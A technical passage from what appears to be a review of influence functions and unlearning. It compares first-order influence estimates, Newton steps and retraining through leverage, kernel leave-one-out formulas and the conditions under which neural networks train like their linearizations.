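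### First-order estimate, Newton step and retraining

In this section the loss is the summed error plus a fixed penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, unless stated otherwise. To compare with Sun and Valaee's averaged loss, read $n\lambda$ for $\lambda$. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the full loss at $\theta^*$, $H_F$ the part of it that comes from the removed examples, and $g$ their summed gradient. The two estimates of the parameter change are

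$$\text{first-order: } H^{-1}g,\qquad\qquad \text{Newton: } (H-H_F)^{-1}g .$$

Retraining finds the true minimizer of the retained loss, whatever its shape.

The first-order estimate measures the effect of reducing the removed examples' weight by an infinitesimal amount, then extrapolates linearly to their complete removal (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019, *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*). It takes less compute than the Newton step because the same inverse works for every possible removal, and the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. The Newton step is rare at large scale because it needs a new matrix for each group, according to Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*.

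Sun and Valaee use the Newton step. Their shortcut for small removals substitutes the full-data Hessian, which reduces the method to the first-order estimate. Removing only a small share of the data does not guarantee that this shortcut is accurate.

### Squared error and the leave-one-out formula

Squared error makes the linearized model's loss quadratic, so the Newton step lands exactly on the retrained model, no matter how many examples leave.

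For a single removed example there is also a closed formula. Take a model with one output, half the squared error as the loss, and starting outputs of zero (otherwise, subtract them from the labels first). This is kernel ridge regression, and its fitted outputs are a linear function of the labels:

$$f(X)=Py,\qquad P=K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The diagonal entry $h_i=P_{ii}$ is the leverage of example $i$, a number between 0 and 1. If the example's label rises by one, the model's prediction for it rises by $h_i$.

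Now let $f_{-i}$ be the model retrained without example $i$. Put the example back, but give it the label $f_{-i}(x_i)$, which is what the retrained model already predicts. The example then adds no error at $f_{-i}$, so $f_{-i}$ is still the minimizer. In other words, deleting an example has the same effect as changing its label from $y_i$ to $f_{-i}(x_i)$. Because the outputs are linear in the labels,

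$$f_{-i}(x_i)-f(x_i)=h_i\big(f_{-i}(x_i)-y_i\big),$$

and rearranging gives the classical leave-one-out formula:

$$y_i-f_{-i}(x_i)=\frac{y_i-f(x_i)}{1-h_i}.$$

The error on an example that the model has never seen is the training error divided by one minus the leverage. At a test input, the label $y_i$ enters the prediction with some weight $P_{ti}$, the $i$-th entry of $K(x_t,X)(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$. The same argument gives

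$$f_{-i}(x_t)-f(x_t)=\frac{a}{1-h_i},\qquad a=-P_{ti}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big).$$

The first-order estimate is $a$, without the division. To see why, remove only a fraction $t$ of the example's weight. The prediction then changes by

$$\frac{t\,a}{1-t\,h_i}.$$

This curve starts with slope $a$ and becomes steeper as $t$ approaches 1. As the example loses weight, it contributes less curvature, so the model moves more for each further reduction in weight. The first-order estimate uses slope $a$ all the way to $t = 1$ and therefore underestimates the total change.

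The two-example model from the previous section shows how much that can matter. Its matrix $P$ has 5/8 on the diagonal and 1/8 elsewhere. For the removed example, the label is 0, the prediction is 1/8 and the weight $P_{ti}$ is 1/4, so $a=1/32\approx0.031$. Dividing by $1-5/8$ gives $1/12\approx0.083$, the change that retraining produced. The first-order estimate $a$ is only three-eighths of that change. Removing the first half of the example's weight changes the prediction by 0.023, and removing the second half causes the remaining 0.061.

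### Why leverage is high in large models

The leverages of all the training outputs add up to the trace of $P$, which depends on the eigenvalues $\kappa_j$ of the kernel matrix:

$$\sum_i h_i=\sum_j\frac{\kappa_j}{\kappa_j+\lambda}.$$

Each term is less than 1 and $K$ has at most $p$ nonzero eigenvalues, so the average leverage is at most $p/(nC)$ when training outputs outnumber parameters. For example, a linear regression on 20,000 patients with 127 features has an average leverage below 0.007, so the first-order estimate for a typical patient is almost exact.

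When parameters outnumber training outputs, this limit disappears. Every eigenvalue of $K$ can be positive, and only the penalty keeps leverage below 1. If every eigenvalue is nine times as large as $\lambda$, every example has leverage 0.9, and the first-order estimate is a tenth of the true change. Sun and Valaee's MNIST network has about 145 parameters for every training output. The kernel form is most useful for models like this, and they are also where the choice between the two Hessians matters most. Even with a million training examples, one can have leverage near 1 if nothing else in the data constrains the model in its direction.

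The first-order estimate is uninformative when the penalty is very weak. The model fits each label almost perfectly, so each example's gradient is close to zero, and so is the estimate. In the two-example model with $\lambda=0.01$, the leverage is 0.993 and the first-order estimate is 0.001, but removing the example changes the prediction by 0.165. The exact formula still works because the training error and $1-h_i$ shrink together, so their ratio stays finite.

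### Correcting the first-order estimate

One can keep most of the savings of the first-order method and still account for leverage. The rescaled influence function, which Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose, computes a Newton step for each example on its own and adds up the results for a group. For linear and logistic regression this only requires dividing each example's first-order estimate by $1-h_i$. In logistic regression the leverage also depends on the curvature of the loss,

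$$h_i=\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i ,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability. The inverse of the full Hessian is enough to compute all these factors.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on five two-class problems from images, email and audio. They trained a logistic regression on fixed features and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training set, either at random or in clusters of similar examples. They refitted the model and measured the change in its predictions and losses. The rescaled estimates agreed with the Newton step and, in nearly every case, with the changes measured by refitting. The first-order estimates were usually too small.

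Two more comparisons confirm the role of leverage. On film reviews with 512 features, the first-order and rescaled estimates were similar when reviews far outnumbered features. As the training set shrank, only the rescaled estimate stayed accurate. On a set of 1,800 dog and fish images with 2,048 features, the first-order estimate became accurate only under a strong penalty.

First-order estimates can rank examples incorrectly because leverage varies between them. When Rubinstein and Hopkins removed groups of cat and dog images, the estimates put the groups in the wrong order, so even a user who needs only a ranking can be misled. Such errors are likely with mislabelled examples, because a flexible model can learn a wrong label almost perfectly, which leaves a small gradient and high leverage. In one experiment, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled test image to the training set of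 a classifier that separates trucks from cars. The first-order method tended to underestimate how much the prediction for that image would change when the image was removed, and the rescaled method came much closer.

Dual influence, as Sun and Valaee compute it, doesn't need this correction because the retained Hessian already accounts for leverage. However, their method requires a new solve for every group.

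### Where cross-entropy adds an error

With cross-entropy, the Newton step is no longer exact because the curvature of the loss depends on the model's predictions. For a two-class model with one output, the second derivative of the loss on an example is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the predicted probability. It equals 0.25 at $q = 0.5$, 0.09 at $q = 0.9$ and about 0.01 at $q = 0.99$. These values are the entries of $S$ in the dual system. The Newton step computes $S$ once, from the predictions before the removal, and treats it as constant, but retraining changes the predictions and therefore $S$.

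The two-example model again allows an exact comparison. The table gives the predicted and actual changes in the test output from removing the example labelled 0. For cross-entropy, the output is the log-odds of class 1, which is zero before the removal.

| Loss | $\lambda$ | Leverage of removed example | First-order | Newton | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
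| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.001 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0.306 | 0.233 | 0.336 | 0.337 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.836 | 0.313 | 1.904 | 1.957 |

In the last row, half of the training data is removed from a weakly penalized model, and the Newton step still comes within 3% of retraining. The first-order estimate is too small by a factor of six. The remaining Newton error arises because retraining raises the retained example's log-odds from 3.36 to 3.91, which lowers the curvature there from 0.032 to 0.019, while the Newton step uses 0.032 throughout.

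Sun and Valaee stop after one Newton step, but a user who needs more accuracy can take another. This requires recomputing $S$ and the slopes of the loss at the new outputs, then solving the system again. The kernel matrix stays the same because the linearized model's gradients don't depend on its parameters. In the last row of the table, a second step gives 1.955. Taking more steps until the outputs stop changing amounts to retraining the linearized model in the dual variables.

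### Removing groups of examples

Groups raise a problem that single examples do not, because examples can stand in for each other. For squared error, the label-changing argument also works for a whole group and gives

$$y_F-f_{-F}(X_F)=(I-P_{FF})^{-1}\big(y_F-f(X_F)\big),$$

where $f_{-F}$ is the model retrained without the group. The block $P_{FF}$ takes the place of the leverage. Its off-diagonal entries measure how much the label of one removed example affects the prediction at another. The same formula covers a single example with $C$ outputs, whose leverage is then a $C$-by-$C$ block.

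Rescaled influence keeps only the diagonal of this block. That works well when the removed examples have little in common, and badly when they are near-duplicates. Suppose the training set contains two copies of an example, each with leverage 0.45. If one copy is removed, the other still constrains the fit, and the true effect is 1.8 times the first-order estimate. If both are removed, every entry of the block is 0.45, and the true effect is $1/(1-0.9)=10$ times the first-order estimate, but rescaled influence still multiplies that estimate by 1.8. Koh and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the Newton step in two-class models such as logistic regression. When $m$ identical copies are removed, the Newton estimate is the first-order estimate divided by one minus $m$ times the leverage of one copy.

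They looked for cases where the first-order estimate would fail. On each of five datasets, they trained a logistic regression and built 1,700 groups, each with between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups were random, while others shared a feature value, formed a cluster or had a strong influence on the same test example. The estimates had large errors and were usually too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

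The first-order estimate was not reliably too small for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. The convexity of the loss helps to explain this exception. A straight-line estimate of a convex loss always lies below the true value, so it understates increases and overstates decreases. When the loss falls, this error counteracts the underestimation caused by leverage.

Koh and colleagues also computed the Newton step for four of the datasets. Its estimates were close to the retraining results on most of them and somewhat less accurate on the hospital readmission data. Most of the first-order error therefore came from using the wrong Hessian rather than from the changing curvature of the loss. They left out the ten-class MNIST model because a separate Newton step for each group required too much computation.

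The good rankings may not carry over to other data. Koh and colleagues constructed examples in which the first-order estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs. Four of their five datasets also had more examples than features, which keeps the average leverage down.

#### How the Newton error grows

If the Hessian were constant, a Newton step would bring the gradient of the loss on the retained data to zero. The error is the gradient that remains, which equals the change in the Hessian along the step multiplied by the step. For small steps, that change is roughly proportional to the step's length, so the error grows roughly with the square of the length.

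Koh and colleagues turned this argument into an upper bound on the Newton step's error. The bound grows with $m^2$ and is inversely proportional to the cube of $\sigma_{\min}+\lambda$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty. When parameters outnumber training outputs, $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero, so halving $\lambda$ makes the bound eight times as large. In practice the error is much smaller than the bound. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that for the small penalties people use, such bounds can fail to shrink even as the dataset grows without limit.

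They derive sharper rates for logistic regression on normally distributed features. If $m$ examples leave at random, then up to constants and logarithmic factors

$$\text{Newton error}\sim\frac{mp}{n^2},\qquad \text{gap between the two estimates}\sim\frac{m^{3/2}p^{1/2}+m^{1/2}p^{3/2}}{n^2}.$$

The gap is larger than the Newton error by a factor of $\sqrt{m/p}+\sqrt{p/m}$. The Newton step therefore has a clear advantage both when $m$ is much smaller than $p$, where leverage is the main problem, and when $m$ is much larger than $p$. In the second case, the removal shrinks the whole Hessian by roughly the share of data removed, which the first-order estimate doesn't take into account. Multiplying the rescaled estimate by $n/(n-m)$ corrects for this shrinkage. In tests on synthetic data and film reviews, the doubly rescaled estimate was substantially more accurate than the singly rescaled one,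 especially for large random removals.

If an adversary chooses the examples, the Newton error rises to about $(m^2+mp)/n^2$. Once $m$ is well above $p$, the gap between the two estimates is of the same order as this error, so these rates no longer guarantee that the Newton step is more accurate.

These results apply to datasets in which $n$ is far larger than both $m^2$ and $p^2$. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect the rates for random removals to hold even when $m$ and $p$ are as large as a fixed fraction of $n$. This conjecture doesn't cover models with more parameters than examples, so the accuracy of the Newton step for linearized neural networks under cross-entropy remains an empirical question.

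### Older kernel versions of the calculation

Statisticians developed leave-one-out shortcuts to avoid refitting regressions. In 1974 David Allen used the division by $1-h_i$ to judge how well a linear regression predicts new data, and in 1977 Dennis Cook built a measure of influential observations from the same quantities. In 1981 Daryl Pregibon extended the approach to logistic regression, where no closed formula gives the model refitted without an observation. He approximated it with a single Newton step from the fitted model, which he found remarkably accurate.

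The kernel version requires one more piece of algebra. For a model with one output and a loss with positive curvature, the dual system from the previous section has the solution

$$\Delta\alpha=-\frac{\alpha^*_i}{G_{ii}}\,G_{:i},\qquad G=\big(K+\lambda S^{-1}\big)^{-1},$$

when a single example $i$ leaves and the penalty stays fixed. Here $S$ covers all the training examples, and $G_{:i}$ is the $i$-th column of $G$. One $n$-by-$n$ inverse therefore gives the Newton estimate for every possible single removal. With half the squared error, $S$ is the identity, and the formula reduces to the exact one for kernel ridge regression.

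Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot published essentially this method for kernel logistic regression in 2008, in *Efficient Approximate Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Kernel Logistic Regression*. Training the model by Newton's method means solving a sequence of weighted kernel ridge regressions, and they applied the closed-form leave-one-out formula to the last one. They did this to estimate the error on unseen data without refitting the model for each example, and used the estimate to choose the kernel and penalty settings.

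In the same year, Debruyne, Hubert and Suykens used first-order influence functions for a similar purpose in kernel regression. Their estimates of the error on unseen data were too low, which Koh and colleagues later explained by noting that the estimates ignored the change in the Hessian. Wang and colleagues, in *Approximate Leave-One-Out for Fast Parameter Tuning in High Dimensions* (2018), derived approximate leave-one-out formulas from both the original optimization problem and its dual, which has one variable per example. They proved that the two versions agree when the loss and the penalty are smooth.

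The main algebra in the 2026 paper is therefore older than the paper. Sun and Valaee start from the dual form of linear regression and cite no work on kernel leave-one-out methods. Their contribution is to apply the calculation to neural networks and adapt it to unlearning. They build the kernel from the network's gradients, so the dual coefficients can be converted back into network parameters. Cross-validation didn't need that step because it only requires predictions. They also handle the removal of arbitrary groups of examples from models with many outputs, and they solve the system iteratively instead of inverting a matrix.

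### The test on infinitely wide networks

An infinitely wide network whose neural tangent kernel stays fixed during training behaves exactly like its linearization. Testing the estimate on such a network therefore removes the error from nonlinearity, which is the main source of error in finite networks. Any remaining disagreement with retraining must come from the Newton step, the conversion of outputs to losses, or incomplete training or solving.

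Sun and Valaee tested two such networks:

- a fully connected network with three hidden layers, trained with cross-entropy on 10,000 MNIST images, 1,000 from each class
- a convolutional network with three convolutional layers, trained with squared error on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, half of them aeroplanes and half automobiles

For both networks, the researchers set $\lambda=0.1$ in the averaged loss. They removed a random half of the images from each class, retrained on the rest and recorded the actual changes in output and loss at ten randomly chosen test images. They plotted these changes against the estimates from the dual system and judged the estimates accurate for both networks.

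The two networks test different things. The convolutional network uses squared error, for which the estimated changes in output are exact in theory, even when half the data is removed. Agreement with retraining therefore shows that the derivation and code are correct and that training and the solver came close enough to convergence. It cannot show how accurate the Newton step is when the curvature changes.

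The estimated changes in loss are approximate because they use a first-order step from outputs to losses. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, the label is 1, and an output falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The loss rises by 0.045, but the first-order estimate is 0.04. This gap grows as the change in output gets larger.

The MNIST network is the more informative case, since cross-entropy makes the Newton step approximate and the removal is large. It is still a fairly mild test, because a random half of each class resembles the half that stays, so the retrained model should make similar predictions. Part of the change comes from the effective penalty, which halves along with the data. Removing a whole class or a cluster of similar images would shift the predictions more and test the constant-curvature assumption harder. The penalty also makes the test easier, as it is ten times as strong as in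 Sun and Valaee's experiment with a finite MNIST network.

Ten test images is a very small sample. The fully connected network has ten outputs, so the plot of output changes contains 100 points, but the ten points for each image are not independent because they come from the same input and the same removal. If the estimate failed badly on one image in four, a sample of ten would still contain no failures about 6% of the time. Repeating the test with other removed sets and a few thousand test images would measure rare errors much better, and would still need only one solve per removed set.

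## Under what conditions does a network train like its linearization?

The results so far are for linearized models. They carry over to an ordinary finite network only if it follows nearly the same training path as its linearization.

### A precise definition

Start both models at $\theta_0$ and train them with the same loss, optimizer, step sizes and order of examples. Let $\theta_t$ be the network's parameters after step $t$, and $\theta_t^{\text{lin}}$ those of the linearization. In Sun and Valaee's sense, the network is linearizable if the two gaps

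$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_t^{\text{lin}}\rVert\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big|f(x,\theta_t)-f^{\text{lin}}(x,\theta_t^{\text{lin}})\big|$$

stay small at every step. They set no threshold for "small", so linearizability is a matter of degree. It also depends on the whole training run, including the data, the loss and the number of steps, and not on the network alone.

At $\theta_0$, a network and its linearization have the same outputs and Jacobian, so their first gradient step is identical. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses the term "lazy training" for the less expected case in which their paths stay close until training stops.

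### The Taylor error

Take one output of the network and its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters. This matrix describes the curvature of the model, not of the loss. Suppose its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is at most $B$ everywhere within a distance $r$ of $\theta_0$. Taylor's theorem then gives

$$\big|f(x,\theta)-f^{\text{lin}}(x,\theta)\big|\le\tfrac12Br^2 .$$

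Over the same distance, the gradient of the output changes by at most $Br$. If the output gradients at $\theta_0$ have length at most $G$, each entry of the kernel matrix changes by at most $2GBr+B^2r^2$. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) prove in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that a model's tangent kernel is constant exactly when the model is linear in its parameters.

The bound can be small because the model has little curvature or because training moves the parameters very little. Wide layers reduce the curvature. A large output scale and a strong penalty both limit the movement.

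### Wide layers

A network with one hidden layer shows how width reduces curvature. Liu and colleagues use

$$f(x,w)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\,\sigma(w_ix),$$

where $N$ is the width, each $v_i$ is fixed at $+1$ or $-1$, and the activation function $\sigma$ is smooth. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}=\frac{v_i\,\sigma'(w_ix)\,x}{\sqrt N},\qquad\frac{\partial^2f}{\partial w_i^2}=\frac{v_i\,\sigma''(w_ix)\,x^2}{\sqrt N},$$

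and all mixed second derivatives are zero. The squared length of the gradient is a sum of $N$ terms of order $1/N$, so it does not shrink as the network widens. The second-derivative matrix is diagonal, so its spectral norm is its largest entry, which is of order $1/\sqrt N$. Liu and colleagues prove the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with smooth activations and a linear output layer. For a convolutional network, the width is the number of channels.

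Each of the $N$ weights changes by about $1/\sqrt N$, so the total distance the parameters move stays roughly constant as the network gets wider. This distance cannot go to zero, because to move an output from its starting value to its label, the parameters must travel at least the initial error divided by the largest gradient norm along the way.

Jacot and colleagues showed that the kernel stays constant in the infinite-width limit, and Lee and colleagues worked out how fast finite networks approach that limit. If the learning rate is below a threshold, the gap between the training paths of the network and its linearization shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the width. Halving the gap therefore requires four times the width, and so sixteen times as many weights between two hidden layers.

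The change in the kernel during training may shrink faster than $1/\sqrt N$ as the width $N$ grows. When Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps, the relative change in the kernel fell at a rate closer to $1/N$. A likely reason is that terms with random signs partly cancel. In the one-layer network above, trained on a single example, the leading term of the kernel change is $1/\sqrt N$ times an average of $N$ terms with random signs. That average is also of order $1/\sqrt N$, so the leading term is of order $1/N$.

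We can't work out from such rates how wide a particular network has to be. *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) gives an explicit sufficient width for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, squared error and a penalty on the distance from the starting weights. When we substitute in the paper's condition on the starting weights, a width of order $n^{10}/(\epsilon^4\lambda^8)$ is enough to bring the network's predictions within about $\epsilon$ of the kernel model's. For $n = 1{,}000$ examples, $n^{10}$ alone is $10^{30}$.

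The experiments needed far less. They compared an example's influence on the test loss, computed with the analytical kernel, with the effect of retraining networks without that example.

| Hidden units | MNIST correlation | CIFAR-10 correlation | CIFAR-10 rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.968 | 0.858 |
| 20,000 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.867 |
| 40,000 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.915 |
| 80,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.961 |

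The theorem is therefore far too pessimistic to help in choosing a width. The experiments are encouraging, but even their narrowest network has about ten times as many hidden units as Sun and Valaee's MNIST network. A correlation also stays high even if every estimate is off by the same factor.

### The scale of the outputs

Chizat and colleagues derive their criterion for lazy training from a single gradient step of size $\eta$. The step reduces the loss $L$ by a fraction of about $\eta\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2/L$. It changes the Jacobian by a fraction of at most $\eta\lVert\nabla L\rVert\,\lVert D^2f\rVert/\lVert J\rVert$, where $D^2f$ is the second derivative of all the training outputs together. Training is lazy if the loss falls a lot while the Jacobian hardly changes, so the first fraction has to be much larger than the second. For half the squared error, $\lVert\nabla L\rVert$ is roughly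 $\lVert J\rVert$ times the size of the initial error, and the condition becomes

$$\kappa=\lVert f(X,\theta_0)-y\rVert\,\frac{\lVert D^2f(X,\theta_0)\rVert}{\lVert J\rVert^2}\ll1 .$$

Multiplying the model's output by a constant $c$ multiplies the second derivative by $c$ and $\lVert J\rVert^2$ by $c^2$. If the initial outputs are zero, the initial error doesn't change, so $\kappa$ scales as $1/c$. The Taylor bound on the linearization error scales the same way, because the second derivative is $c$ times larger but the parameters need to move only $1/c$ as far, which gives $c\times(1/c)^2=1/c$.

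One can easily make the initial outputs zero by subtracting $f(x,\theta_0)$ from the model, which leaves the Jacobian unchanged, or by pairing every hidden unit with another that has the same input weights and the opposite output weight. Increasing the initial weights has a similar effect to increasing $c$. In a ReLU network with $q$ layers and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by $2^q$.

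A small $\kappa$ guarantees laziness only for a limited time, because small differences in the Jacobian change the later steps. For squared error, Chizat and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps of a standard length the output gap is at most about $T^2\kappa$ times the initial error. With $\kappa=0.0001$, this bound is 1% of the initial error after 10 steps and 100% after 100. They also prove a bound that holds however long training lasts, but it requires a Jacobian of full row rank and a loss that is strongly convex in the outputs, which cross-entropy is not. With cross-entropy, if the model can separate the classes perfectly and there is no regularization penalty, the parameters keep growing and the linearization eventually fails.

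The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, since training can be lazy even with a large $\kappa$.

#### Width or scale?

Chizat and colleagues attribute lazy training to an often implicit choice of scale. Liu and colleagues reject this explanation for wide networks. In the networks that Jacot and colleagues studied, the initial outputs are neither zero nor rescaled, so the initial error stays large, and $\kappa$ becomes small because the curvature becomes small.

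Changing the factor in front of the one-layer network shows that both accounts are partly right. If the factor is $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$, the curvature is even smaller, of order $1/N$. But the gradient also shrinks, to order $1/\sqrt N$, so the parameters have to move $\sqrt N$ times as far to fit the labels, and $Br^2$ stays the same at any width. The result of Liu and colleagues applies within a fixed distance of the initial parameters, and the scale of the outputs determines whether training stays within that distance.

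Chizat and colleagues compared the two factors by training networks with one hidden layer to match a network with three hidden units on 100-dimensional inputs. With the factor $1/\sqrt N$, wider networks became lazy and generalized poorly, while with $1/N$ the test loss stayed close to zero. Influence is easier to compute for lazy networks, but their hidden units can't adapt to the data.

### Nonlinear outputs and narrow layers

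Width doesn't help if a nonlinear function $\phi$ follows the last layer. The second derivative of $\phi(f)$ is

$$\phi''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top+\phi'(f)\,\nabla^2f .$$

The second term vanishes as the network widens, but the first depends on the gradient, which does not shrink. Liu and colleagues trained networks with between 30 and 1,000,000 hidden units on 60 synthetic examples from three classes, using cross-entropy. They computed the kernel for both the class scores and the softmax probabilities, using the same parameters throughout. The kernel of the scores became nearly constant as width increased, while the kernel of the probabilities changed substantially at every width.

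For dual influence, $f$ should therefore be the class scores, with softmax as part of the loss. The Newton step then accounts for the curvature of softmax through the matrix $S$. This choice also makes the loss convex in the outputs, as the dual derivation requires.

A single narrow layer can also prevent linearity. If one unit feeds $N$ units in the next layer, each of the $N$ responds nonlinearly to a change in that unit, and their curvatures add up. Liu and colleagues prove for one such network that, with high probability, the curvature stays above a positive constant however wide the other layers become. They also trained networks with 10,000 units in the outer hidden layers and between 3 and 1,000 in the middle one. The change in the kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of the middle layer's width.

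Their theorems assume smooth activations, so they do not directly cover ReLU, which is piecewise linear. A ReLU network is still nonlinear in its parameters because its units switch on and off and the weights of successive layers multiply each other.

### A penalty on distance from the start

Sun and Valaee's loss contains the penalty $\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, which limits the movement directly. At the start the penalty is zero, so the loss $L(\theta_0)$ consists only of the initial error. Gradient descent with small enough steps never increases the loss, and the error is never negative, so at every step

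$$\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert^2\le L(\theta_0),\qquad\text{hence}\qquad r\le\sqrt{\frac{2L(\theta_0)}{\lambda}} .$$

The Taylor error is then at most $B\,L(\theta_0)/\lambda$. With initial outputs of zero, labels of $\pm1$, and a loss of half the squared error, $L(\theta_0)=0.5$, so the parameters can move a distance of at most 10 when $\lambda=0.01$ and at most 1 when $\lambda=1$.

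Ordinary weight decay (the penalty on $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$) does not have this effect, because it pulls the parameters towards zero instead of $\theta_0$. Sun and Valaee's remedy of moving the reference point to zero works for a linear model but not for a multilayer network. When all parameters of a network with ReLU or tanh units are zero, the derivative with respect to every weight is zero, because it contains a factor of either another layer's weights or a hidden unit's output. Only the output biases have nonzero derivatives, so the kernel has the same value for every pair of inputs.

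#### Sun and Valaee's penalty experiment

Sun and Valaee tested the effect of the penalty on a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units and a single output. The training set had 10,000 MNIST images, half of them 3s and half 8s. The network had about 5.8 million parameters, or 580 for every training output. For each of several values of $\lambda$, they trained the network and its linearization for 4,000 epochs, with squared error, full-batch gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1. They describe the set-up with the ordinary weight decay loss, but they discuss the results in terms of the penalty on distance from $\theta_0$, on which their argument relies.

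As the penalty increased, the network's parameters and predictions stayed closer to those of its linearization during training, and the gradients of both models approached zero faster, but test accuracy got progressively worse. The penalty still mattered even with 580 parameters per training output.

They then removed images of both digits and estimated the retrained network with parameter-space influence and with dual influence. Both estimates matched the retrained network better when the penalty was larger.

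This result supports the advice to use a strong penalty, but it does not isolate the effect of linearity. A larger $\lambda$ also brings training closer to convergence, adds curvature to the loss in every direction and lowers leverage, all of which improve influence estimates even in a linear model. The loss of accuracy also has more than one possible cause, because a strong penalty keeps the network from changing its hidden units but would also keep a purely linear model from fitting the labels.

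### What nonlinearity does to each form

Parameter-space influence and dual influence are identical for a linearized model, but they differ for a real network. With the summed loss from the previous section, the network's Hessian on the retained examples is

$$H_R=J_R(\theta^*)^\top S\,J_R(\theta^*)+\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_{i,c}\,\nabla^2f_c(x_i,\theta^*)+\lambda I ,$$

where $J_R(\theta^*)$ is the retained part of the Jacobian at the trained parameters. The first term is the Gauss-Newton term, which depends only on first derivatives of the model. The middle term multiplies the slope of the loss at each output by the curvature of the model there. The kernel matrix contains only inner products of gradients, so dual influence omits this middle term.

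When the penalty is weak, the omitted term can matter even if the model fits its training data well and the slopes $u$ are small, although small slopes are often used to justify the omission. Removing an example frees any direction that only this example constrained. The Gauss-Newton term is zero there, so the only curvature left comes from $\lambda$ and the omitted term. In a model that nearly fits all its labels, the slopes are roughly proportional to $\lambda$, so the omitted term can remain significant relative to $\lambda$ as both shrink.

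Leaving this term out also guarantees that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, because only the Gauss-Newton term remains. With the term included, the Hessian can be indefinite, as in Koh and Liang's convolutional network, and conjugate gradient may then fail.

The two forms also use different Jacobians. Parameter-space influence uses the gradients at $\theta^*$, and Sun and Valaee's kernel uses those at $\theta_0$. Computing the kernel at $\theta^*$ avoids this mismatch. If the gradient of the network's loss is zero there, the trained parameters still satisfy $\theta^*-\theta_0=J(\theta^*)^\top\alpha^*$, even though the network is nonlinear. The dual algebra then gives the same parameter change as parameter-space influence without the omitted term. This also works for ordinary weight decay, with zero in place of $\theta_0$ in the equation. However, one can compute this kernel matrix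 only after training, and the equation fails if training stops early.

With this kernel, the network has to be close to linear only between $\theta^*$ and the retrained parameters, which are usually much closer to $\theta^*$ than to $\theta_0$. However, the estimate then describes a minimum near $\theta^*$, and retraining a nonlinear network from scratch may reach a different one. This is unlikely if the network stays close to linear over the whole training path.

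#### A one-parameter example

Let the model be $f(\theta)=\theta+\theta^2/4$ for every input, with $\theta_0=0$. The training set has two examples, labelled 1 and 0. The loss is half the summed squared error plus $\frac\lambda2\theta^2$. The table shows how the prediction changes when we remove the example labelled 0.

| | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before removal | 0.358 | 0.088 |
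| Change after retraining | 0.229 | 0.0090 |
| Newton step, complete Hessian | 0.239 | 0.0090 |
| Newton step without the omitted term | 0.206 | 0.0086 |
| Dual influence, kernel at $\theta_0$ | 0.179 | 0.0080 |

With the weaker penalty, dual influence is 22% too small, partly because of the omitted term and partly because the gradient grows from 1 at $\theta_0$ to 1.17 at $\theta^*$. The stronger penalty halves the relative error, but the model then learns very little, predicting only 0.088 when the best fit to the two labels is 0.5.

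Some influence estimates remain inaccurate even for a linearized network. Zhang and Zhang prove that, as a network gets wider, the first-order parameter-space estimate approaches the first-order estimate for the kernel model, not the result of retraining. The error from leverage therefore remains at any width.

### Checks before using the kernel

Several measurements can show whether a particular network is close enough to linear. Sun and Valaee recorded the output gap, the parameter distance and the gradient norm. Liu et al. and Lee et al. measured the change in the kernel, and Chizat et al. measured the stability of activations.

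| Check | How to compute it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Output gap | Train the network and its linearization side by side and compare their predictions on held-out inputs | Needs a second training run |
| Taylor error | Evaluate the linearization at the trained network's parameters and compare it with the network's outputs | Misses differences between the two training paths |
| Parameter distance | Divide $\lVert\theta_t-\theta_t^{\text{lin}}\rVert$ by the distance the network has moved from $\theta_0$ | Needs a second training run |
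| Kernel change | Compute $\lVert K_t-K_0\rVert_F/\lVert K_0\rVert_F$ on a sample of inputs, where $F$ denotes the root of the summed squared entries | An average can hide large changes for a few inputs |
| Stability of activations | Find the share of ReLU units that are active for the same inputs before and after training | Misses the nonlinearity from layers multiplying each other |
| Gradient norm | Measure the gradient of the full loss at the end of training | Detects unfinished training, not nonlinearity |

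The Taylor error is the easiest measure to start with, because automatic differentiation can compute the linearization's outputs in one forward pass per batch, without storing the Jacobian or doing any further training. Dividing the parameter distance by the length of the initial parameter vector can be misleading. If a network moves by only 1% of that length, the result is tiny even if the network and its linearization moved in unrelated directions.

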